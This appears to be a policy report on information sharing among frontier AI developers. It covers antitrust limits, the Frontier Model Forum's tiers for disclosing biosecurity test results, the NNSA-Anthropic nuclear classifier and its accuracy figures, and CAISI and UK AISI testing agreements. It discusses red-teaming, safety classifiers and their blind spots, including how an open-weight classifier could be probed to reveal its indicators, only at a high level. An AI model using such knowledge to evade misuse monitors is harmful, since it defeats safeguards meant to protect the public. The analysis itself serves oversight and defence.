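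There is little evidence of how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS calling for government action, cites clear evidence that Chinese companies have tried to distil leading models and argues that the industry's own defences are insufficient. These attempts don't show how much the resulting models owe to copying, and Bloomberg reported that the three American companies had not supplied evidence of this.

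*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript of a June hearing at which Meserole suggested a connection between the distillation of American models and their shrinking lead over foreign ones. He said the lag between leading American and foreign models had fallen from between 12 and 18 months to roughly four to six, while an ecosystem for distilling American models grew. The timing fits his explanation, but improvements in the foreign laboratories' own research could also explain the shorter lag.

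Meserole's testimony also casts doubt on how far the cooperation went. He told the hearing that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that it had not discussed how to counter it. Bloomberg's report described a broader effort to prevent distillation. Meserole's account deserves more weight because he gave it on the record and under oath. But he was asking the government for clearer guidance, which gave him some reason to stress the constraints.

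No public document says whether the exchange about distillation falls under the March 2025 agreement. It could count as information about threats, a category that includes unauthorised access to models. Recipients would then have to use it only for safety and security, but this rule would hardly limit them, because a company that stops others from copying its model protects both the public and its own revenue.

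### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually apply one of two tests. They condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. An exchange of technical warnings would normally fall under the rule of reason.

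Antitrust risk depends heavily on what members share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, compares sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques to sharing cyber threat information, which American agencies have long accepted. It places discussions of release dates, training investment and model capabilities closer to what antitrust law prohibits. This is a problem for the Forum because capabilities of concern are one of its three categories of shared information. If Company A warns its rivals that an unreleased model gives novices real help with virology, it also reveals that it has a strong scientific model on the way. The company can reduce the problem by describing the test and leaving out the model's size, price and release date.

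Existing legal protection covers cyber threats better than biological ones. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015 Congress exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, saw some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant research shared between AI companies, but recommended that Congress say so expressly. A finding about a model's skill in virology looks much less like a cyber threat than a jailbreak, which at least resembles a software flaw, so the exemption probably covers it less clearly.

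Another statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, encourages joint research. Under it, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff recovers its actual losses instead of three times that amount. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Partly for that reason, *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of proposals for a joint slowdown by the law firm Holland & Knight, found only partial protection in existing statutes. Members who warn each other about a dangerous capability aren't agreeing to produce less, so this exclusion is a smaller obstacle for them.

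Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had not issued a replacement when the newsletter AI Central later published *The "Safety" Cartel*, an essay critical of the laboratories' cooperation. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the Forum has not said whether it has asked for such a review.

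Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that would allow AI companies to share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relayed a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress were still pressing for other additions to that bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the exemption had probably not become law by then. The proposal would protect warnings about pathogens and complaints about copying in the same way, so the safety and commercial purposes of sharing would remain as closely joined as they are now.

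Much of the recent public criticism concerns a different request. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning building barriers around established companies. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

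The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports what a group of antitrust experts thought about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited a Supreme Court case in which engineers had tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding as protecting the public.

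These objections apply less to the exchange of threat information. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division who opposes an exemption, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any leading laboratory that had a concern. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

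Many officials think safety cooperation is lawful, but government guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can bring their own antitrust cases. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public support for slower development. The suit gives the Forum members' lawyers a reason to be careful, although it doesn't concern the Forum's exchanges.

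Antitrust law gives the Forum no good reason to keep safety information from smaller companies. Mondaq advises companies cooperating on safety to assess whether their arrangement could exclude others. A benefit limited to the largest competitors is easier to challenge than one open to any qualified developer.

### Commercial benefit and intent to exclude

Members very probably gain commercially from the Forum's exchanges. Information about copying helps them protect their sales, and a warning from a rival may save them the cost of finding a flaw themselves. Some members also have a financial stake in others, which gives them a reason to want their fellow members to do well against outsiders. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon has a large investment in Anthropic. The size of the benefit is unknown. Even if the estimate of billions in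 lost profit is right, it covers all unauthorised distillation, and the Forum's exchanges may prevent only a small part of that distillation.

There is no public evidence that members intend to exclude others. Such evidence might be an internal message about keeping rivals ignorant, or a decision to reject a qualified applicant because it competed with a member. The reported effort against copying is directed at Chinese laboratories that members accuse of taking their outputs, and it does not indicate that members want to keep biological warnings from Mistral, Cohere or a university. The Forum has also said since February 2026 that it intends to try sharing with other frontier companies. This is some evidence against an intent to exclude them, although outsiders will not benefit from the plan until they receive information.

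The critics' argument doesn't depend on intent, however. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that the laboratories cooperate on safety in the areas where they compete, and that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a rival's model can pass it. Access to threat information could have a similar effect. If six companies have a better biological test that a seventh lacks, the seventh may have to delay its release while it builds one, or release a model whose dangers it has failed to detect.

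## Which biological findings are published, and which stay in trusted networks?

The information-sharing agreement covers what Forum members tell one another. On March 18, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum also published guidance on who should receive information from biological safety tests, which it divides into three reporting tiers. The public should learn what the testers asked, roughly how they worked and what they found. Trusted networks may also receive the details needed to repeat the test. Specific weaknesses and private data should stay with the few people who need them to protect the model. The guidance reflects the members' preliminary thinking and is not binding.

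### The three tiers

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; area of biology; high-level methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested†; example tasks†; method of analysis†; main findings†; limitations |
| Trusted network | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models†; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation†; model enhancements† |
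| Private | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities†; training data; private datasets |

A dagger marks information that may belong in a different tier depending on the results.

Under the scheme, testers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. A tester who is unsure whether the description of a laboratory task would help someone cause harm should keep it within the trusted network, even if it is probably harmless.

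For eight of the 18 kinds of information, how widely to share depends on the results. Testers should normally name the models they tested, for example, but not if one of them has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum suggests that a vulnerability may be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. With an open-weight model, however, the weakness could still be exploited in downloaded copies after that period.

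Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and a test that found nothing is less useful to someone planning misuse. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. The public would then learn much less about dangerous models than about safe ones. That limits the hazard, but findings about dangerous models are the ones that a company about to release a similarly capable model most needs.

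The experts also disagreed about model enhancements, the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model, such as further training or connecting it to software tools. Many thought testers should publish these methods. The Forum found too little consensus for that and put the methods in the trusted-network tier, but suggested that testers could publish the hours they spent or their general approach. Unless readers know how much effort went into the testing, they can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers made little effort.

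The Forum suggests in a footnote that evaluators might sometimes share private datasets through trusted networks, and gives itself as an example. It therefore both writes the rules and is one of the places where restricted material may go. Its members' agreement also lets them exchange vulnerabilities, which under the guidance testers should normally keep even from trusted networks. The agreement and the guidance are consistent only if a rival whose model may have the same flaw counts as someone responsible for fixing it. On that reading, a member can receive warnings that a trusted outsider would not.

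### One uplift study under the scheme

Suppose Company A recruits 200 people with no laboratory experience and gives them harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work. Half use the company's new model and half use only the internet. Thirty per cent of those with the model finish all the tasks, compared with 18 per cent of those without it. The researchers trace most of the difference to one stage of the work. They also find that the company's classifier misses a certain type of conversation.

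A small developer outside the Forum with a model of similar ability would learn from the public report that Company A ran a controlled trial in a particular area of biology. The report would describe who the volunteers were, how many in each group succeeded, how the researchers analysed the results and what the study couldn't establish. It might also include an example task with the sensitive words removed. This would be a valuable warning to the developer that its own model may give novices real help.

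The developer wouldn't learn at which stage the model helped most, which threat model the tasks represented, how the researchers had prepared the model, or exactly how they ran and marked the tasks. Company A could share all of this if it treated the developer as part of a trusted network. The classifier's blind spot and the volunteers' conversations with the model would stay with Company A, its evaluators and perhaps a government agency.

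The small developer would know it might have a problem, but not where to look. It could block a wide range of biological questions, which would turn away legitimate scientists, or pay for its own study. If Company A concluded that the 12-point difference crossed its threshold, it might publish only that the risk was high and leave out even the two success rates.

### How much testers publish in practice

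The Forum helped to fund a study of whether AI improves novices' performance in biology, and the researchers published more than the Forum's guidance recommends. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

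The Forum recommends that the in-depth methods of uplift studies stay in trusted networks or remain private. Hong and colleagues nevertheless published the pass mark for each task, the models that participants could use and the results for each step. These details let readers see that the group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although the headline result showed no difference. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to settle the question, since it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

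According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the trial's results and decide whether and when to release them. The board authorised publication, and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. The Forum and another funder, the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, lists ten board members, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

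The Forum holds one of the board's ten seats, which doesn't give it control, and there is no sign that it withheld anything. This study was also easy to publish because its materials were harmless and its results were fairly reassuring. A board could withhold a more alarming result, but if the funders had announced the study beforehand, as the Forum did here, outsiders would at least know that something was missing.

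Companies have published less about tests of their own models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, using a checklist they had helped write. None of the reports included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark. The Forum, to which all three companies belong, had recommended in March 2025, before any of the reports appeared, that every benchmark report include one with the hazardous details removed. No report fully described how the testers had prepared the model, or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

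The sample is small and dates from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. Some outside evaluators also publish their own summaries. SecureBio reported that one unreleased model, which it tested with the biological content filters off, beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on fixed question sets. The model's performance was strong but less conclusive on longer tasks that it carried out itself. Another developer could judge from such a summary how far the leading models have advanced, but not whether its own model has reached the same point.

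### The Forum's biological briefs

Besides the tiers, the Forum has published four main briefs on biological risk. Its December 2024 taxonomy of evaluations sorts tests by method and by what they measure: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge, or the ability to carry out biological work automatically. Its list of 18 public documents about biological tests is probably the most practical part for an outsider, since a developer starting from nothing could use it to plan a testing programme and find benchmarks to run. The Forum said it would next match specific threat models to types of test, which would reveal gaps. No title on its publications list up to July 2026 suggests that it has published this work, and its tiers would keep the full threat models out of public view.

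The biosafety thresholds brief of May 2025 helps more with writing a safety policy. It printed the thresholds of the Frontier Model Forum's six members together, so a small company could easily adapt their wording. The brief also listed five abilities that may indicate a model has reached the common threshold, ranging from expert-level scientific reasoning to independent biological research, and suggested kinds of tests for them. But it gave no score at which any of these abilities becomes worrying, and said the field had not settled what combination of evidence is enough, so a developer would not learn from it what result should stop a release.

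The July 2025 taxonomy of mitigations is the most useful of the four for someone building safeguards. In it, the Frontier Model Forum described how each safeguard applies to biology and where it falls short. The Forum also marked which methods appear in every member's safety policy, which appear in only some, and which are still experimental. Outsiders can see that the large companies treat refusal training and automated monitoring as standard, because both appear in every policy. One experimental idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, which might also mislead legitimate researchers.

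The Forum did not say which combination of safeguards works best, and it gave no error rates or training data. A company could use the brief to decide that it needs a classifier, but it would need other sources to build one. Open-weight developers would get less from the brief, because they can't use the monitoring and access controls after releasing a model. The Forum also listed secure networks for sharing threat information as a separate safeguard, which implies that a developer outside every such network has one fewer defence.

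The July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools is mostly a warning. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished between helping novices do what experts can already do and helping experts do greater harm than before. It advised developers to monitor an agent's use of tools, code and data across a whole task, because a single exchange may look harmless. It also warned that protections built into individual biological tools probably won't be enough. This advice could improve the design of a monitoring system, but the brief contains no test for the problem it describes.

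A careful developer could use the four briefs to write a policy and plan its tests. The briefs don't include a test set, a full threat model or members' unpublished results, so the developer would have to get the test questions and numbers from other sources.

### The argument for secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that both detailed data and a bare idea can be hazardous, and that drawing attention to a fact can do harm even if the fact is already known.

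Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied this thinking to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They argued that information, rather than biological material, was increasingly the main security concern. They therefore advised researchers to try to foresee hazards before they begin, consider how much a finding would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. The Forum's trusted networks are one way to do this.

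Nobody can undo publication, so it makes sense to share a finding through a restricted channel first and publish it later, if testers and safeguard builders can get most of its benefit through that channel.

That condition is the easiest part of the argument to challenge, because the channel has to reach everyone who needs the information, including developers of capable open-weight models.

Advocates of openness agree that testers should withhold some information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), whose *STREAM (ChemBio)* introduced the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, would allow developers to withhold details that aren't widely known about acquiring weapons, completing critical parts of an attack, or handling particular pathogens. The disagreement is over methods, threat models and the interpretation of results, most of which the Forum puts in the trusted-network tier.

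### Replication, shared errors and public knowledge

Outsiders can't repeat a study from an outline, and they may not be able to tell a careful test from a careless one. McCaslin and colleagues cited cases in which companies manipulated or hid safety evidence, including Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's data on the drug Vioxx. An AI company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer reassuring results.

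McCaslin and colleagues proposed that developers remove sensitive details from public reports, show those details to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, suggests that testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential plan before they begin. If they later revealed the plan, others could check that it hadn't changed. Testers would also explain how they address the risk that unfavourable results go unreported. These methods would give outsiders more reason to believe Company A's result, but another developer still wouldn't have the test and so couldn't run it on its own model.

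Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in an easier multiple-choice format, and it scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. When SecureBio, which built the test, later used the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed and colleagues explained that the easier format may have hidden real progress. They could identify the problem because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had published its method. If six companies relied on a confidential test with a similar flaw, all six might miss the same increase in ability.

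Lewis and colleagues examined a case in which withholding biological information delayed the correction of a mistake. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. When other laboratories eventually studied the toxin, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Withholding the sequence was still a reasonable precaution given what the researchers believed.

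Defenders of trusted networks can reply that the networks include government scientists and outside researchers, who may be better at finding errors than a larger, less expert public. This is a good argument if the reviewers are independent of the people who designed the test, but expertise alone is not enough. Before the Active Site trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks. Fewer than 7 per cent of each group did.

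Another objection is that much of the material is already public. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the Forum drew its stages of biological threat creation partly from published reports. Withholding such material from smaller developers may hinder their testing while doing little to stop someone determined to misuse it.

However, a document that collects scattered facts, checks them and identifies the important ones saves someone planning misuse a lot of work. Bostrom's point about attention also applies to facts that anyone could find. A test result can also be new even when all the biology behind it is already known, because nobody knows where a particular model helps most until someone measures it. Prior publication is therefore a better reason for releasing general threat models and methods than for releasing detailed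 results about one model. The Forum makes no explicit exception for threat models that other researchers have already published.

The restricted tiers also contain commercial secrets. The Forum's guidance covers test materials that are too proprietary or too hazardous to release, and it gives proprietary concerns as one reason to withhold training data. A company may be entitled to protect its trade secrets, but the danger of a biological attack doesn't justify keeping trade secrets. If a company withholds a test without giving its reason, the developer that asked for it can't tell whether the company is protecting the public or its competitive position.

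### Who decides whether a developer is trusted?

The Frontier Model Forum has published no criteria for admission to a trusted network. Its guidance lists "other AI model developers" among the possible recipients and doesn't limit them to Forum members. An outside company could receive in-depth methods and full threat models, but whoever holds the information decides whether to share it. A company that is left out may not know that the information exists, and if it does know, it has no published standard to cite and no body to appeal to.

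One reason to leave the decision to the holder is that a fixed list of requirements might admit a company that met them on paper while hiding weak security or bad intentions. Another is that the holder may need to warn someone quickly. But discretion also favours companies that already know each other. Forum membership may substitute for a standard, since members have met published criteria and signed a common agreement. A non-member with equally good security has no comparable way to prove it.

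Organisations can state in public what they expect of people who handle sensitive biological data. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asks applicants for the research placements described in *Active Site* to show that they can recognise and handle hazardous information. Fellows may work with chat logs and laboratory notebooks from a 2026 study of novices. This requirement applies to individual researchers, and the Forum has published no equivalent for companies.

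## What do governments tell partner laboratories about nuclear and biological threats?

Governments give a few AI developers threat information that the developers couldn't work out for themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation may concern nuclear weapons development. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British testing bodies, tell their partners about weaknesses in safeguards and gaps in safety evidence. These arrangements are separate from the Forum, and one of CAISI's partners, xAI, is not a member.

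Developers need government help more for nuclear threats than for biological ones. Biologists publish most of their work, so a company can hire virologists to write test questions and mark the answers. Much of the knowledge needed to mark a test on nuclear weapons is classified. If a model answers a question about weapons design, staff without a security clearance can't tell whether the answer is accurate, and a government expert who told them might confirm a secret. Anthropic said it did not assess nuclear risk alone because the information is sensitive.

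The NNSA, part of the US Department of Energy, leads the American government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI*, while the department coordinates with other agencies on chemical and biological threats.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

In April 2024 NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The specialists later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

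After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began to develop a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators to distinguish conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested it with invented prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

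Anthropic therefore received conclusions drawn from classified knowledge, and may never have learned why a particular indicator matters. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's team. WIRED reported that the list is controlled but not classified, which would mean the government restricts who may have it but doesn't require a security clearance.

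If so, classification doesn't prevent the NNSA from giving the list to a small company with no cleared staff. But Anthropic probably isn't free to publish or share the list, so another developer would need the agency's consent to get it. An open-weight developer could use the indicators to filter its training data or to monitor a version of the model that it hosts itself. But if it released the model's weights with a classifier built from the list, anyone could probe the classifier to learn what the list contains.

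### What the accuracy figures mean

In Anthropic's test, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that it mistook the remaining 5.2 per cent for benign. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, which Anthropic rounds to 96.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning. A test of 300 prompts would have had about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 benign ones.

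The small number of benign prompts makes "no false positives" a weaker result than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in every 100 would still have about a 44 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81.

An error rate of 1 per cent would be a serious problem on real traffic, where concerning conversations are rare. If ten out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them but would also flag about 1,000 innocent ones. About 99 per cent of its warnings would be false, even though it labelled 99 per cent of the conversations correctly.

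The detection rate may not carry over to real traffic either. Anthropic and the NNSA created prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but real users ask ambiguous questions, and anyone trying to misuse the model has reason to hide what they want. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test included prompts already used for training, the score would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones. Anthropic has not said whether it kept a separate test set.

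Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and said it performed well, but published no error rates for real conversations. It did report that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. A company that copied only the classifier would need another way to review such cases.

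The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This shows that it worked outside the original test, but the red-teamers' prompts were deliberately concerning. To estimate how many real attempts go undetected, Anthropic would have to examine a sample of the conversations the classifier didn't flag. The sample would have to be very large because such attempts are rare.

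### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier protects anyone. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier to protect.

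Anthropic considers nuclear technology inherently dual-use because the physics behind reactors also applies to weapons. It argues that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge.

Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a secret it has never encountered. But it might combine scattered public facts into something more useful than any one of them, or infer a result that isn't in its training data. The NNSA may have learned from its red-teaming whether Claude could do this to a dangerous degree, but neither the agency nor Anthropic has published the results. The classifier might also help Anthropic find people trying to misuse Claude, even if the model can't give them what they want.

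A company without the classifier loses very little if Khlaaf is right. But if Anthropic is right, other developers may have equally capable models that pose a danger their own staff aren't qualified to detect.

### The promise to share the approach

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it said it would share its approach with the Forum and hoped the partnership would become a blueprint that "any AI developer can use" to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. In its longer technical account, however, Anthropic wrote of making the resources available to "other leading AI companies", a much smaller group.

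Anthropic promised to share its approach, but not the indicators, the test prompts or the classifier. Other developers would learn from the approach how a company and a weapons agency can test a safeguard without exchanging secrets, which Anthropic's published account already explains. They would still need the indicators, which the NNSA would have to provide. The agency produced its list of indicators after testing Claude for a year, and it has not publicly offered to do the same for every developer.

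An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. This is plausible for a large company that already monitors users' conversations and has staff to review flagged ones, but less plausible for a small company that would have to set up monitoring first.

No other company, inside or outside the Forum, is publicly known to have adopted the classifier or built one from the NNSA's indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists the August 2025 Axios report under news. A later Forum paper links to Anthropic's account of the classifier while discussing possible safeguards, but names no other company that uses it.

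Other members may have adopted the tool without announcing it, since companies seldom describe in detail how they detect misuse. If Anthropic shared it through the Forum's confidential exchange, only the other five members would have received it. Non-members would have to approach Anthropic or the NNSA directly.

A political dispute that began over how the Pentagon could use Claude has since made the partnership's future uncertain. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and agencies began to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Department of Energy then started reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The order affected more than the classifier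 project, since Claude was also available across Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

On August 27 a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to designate the company a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said publicly whether their nuclear work continues. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without the agency, but it would no longer receive updated indicators or have anyone with the necessary clearance to check its changes. So far the arrangement has depended on one company's relations with the government, and a developer that copied it would also risk losing the government's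 help if relations broke down.

### The Forum's nuclear workshops

The Forum avoided classified information. During 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. It published a summary of them, *Research Update*, on January 30, 2026. Experts said at the outset that AI's nuclear risks are hard to assess without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The participants therefore set aside weapons development and considered how to protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities.

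They identified theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage of a facility as the most serious outcomes. They thought AI could, in theory, help an attacker draw conclusions from scattered public information, plan an attack or deceive staff. The Forum described these findings as preliminary. It expected AI to worsen existing threats more than create new ones, and noted that nuclear sites have physical barriers and mature security systems with no close equivalent in biology or cybersecurity.

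The summary partly supports Khlaaf's view. It describes access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor, so the Forum suggested that strengthening security at nuclear sites might deserve more attention than testing what AI models can do. However, the workshops weren't designed to assess weapons knowledge, so they can't show whether the NNSA's classifier is necessary.

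Even for civilian sites, much of the information about security procedures, weaknesses and realistic threats is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. According to the Forum, developers without this information struggle to work out how harm might occur, design good tests and set meaningful thresholds. Forum members face this obstacle as well as outsiders, and admitting more companies wouldn't remove it.

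The summary is public, but it contains no test or detailed threat model. The Forum said its future work might include nuclear-risk tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Such tests would be especially useful to outsiders because the Forum could share them without government permission. Experts would first have to review them for information hazards, as they do the Forum's biological material.

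### Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI has publicly announced agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. All but xAI are Forum members. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Meta, have no publicly announced agreement with CAISI, although they receive information through the Forum.

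Under the agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the models can do. The agreements also support information sharing and testing in classified environments. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the risks CAISI evaluates include biological and chemical weapons.

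Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. NIST, which houses CAISI, has not said how much of this feedback reaches the companies. When a test depends on classified knowledge, the company may learn only that it has a problem, without the full explanation.

UK AISI has tested models from at least Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed description of what a company gets in return. US and UK government testers found weaknesses in the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to improve its safeguards, and in one case redesigned their underlying structure.

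The testers also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about what counts as sufficient evidence, how to monitor a model after release and how quickly to respond to problems. They pointed out where its threat models might need more support. Such advice is valuable because a developer may not notice a mistaken assumption in its own threat model, and a test based on the same assumption won't reveal it.

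Anthropic's account describes government expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, but doesn't mention biology. No public document shows a government giving a company a biological equivalent of the NNSA's list. A government may have done so in secret, since the agreements allow classified work. The available evidence shows that partners learn about faults in their safeguards, but not how much they learn about biological threats themselves.

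Partners also have to put a lot of work into the arrangement. Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its models, internal documents about its safeguards and direct access to its classifiers' scores. Its staff were in touch with the government teams every day at critical times. A company with a handful of safety engineers would have trouble keeping this up.

### Can smaller and open-weight developers get the same help?

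The US government has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. NIST's announcement doesn't limit CAISI's agreements to large companies or closed models, and some of CAISI's partners also publish open-weight models. But NIST named no admission criteria, so a small developer may ask for an agreement without knowing what would qualify it. All five announced partners are large developers or backed by one of the world's richest companies or people.

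CAISI's capacity is probably one limit. Each evaluation takes specialists' time, and an agency concerned with national security has good reason to start with the most capable models. A small developer would then have to wait even if CAISI did not intend to exclude it.

CAISI can download an open-weight model after release and test it without the developer's cooperation. It has evaluated DeepSeek's V4, for example, although DeepSeek is not among its announced partners. A developer without an agreement can read whatever CAISI publishes about its model, but it doesn't get private advice or a chance to fix problems before release.

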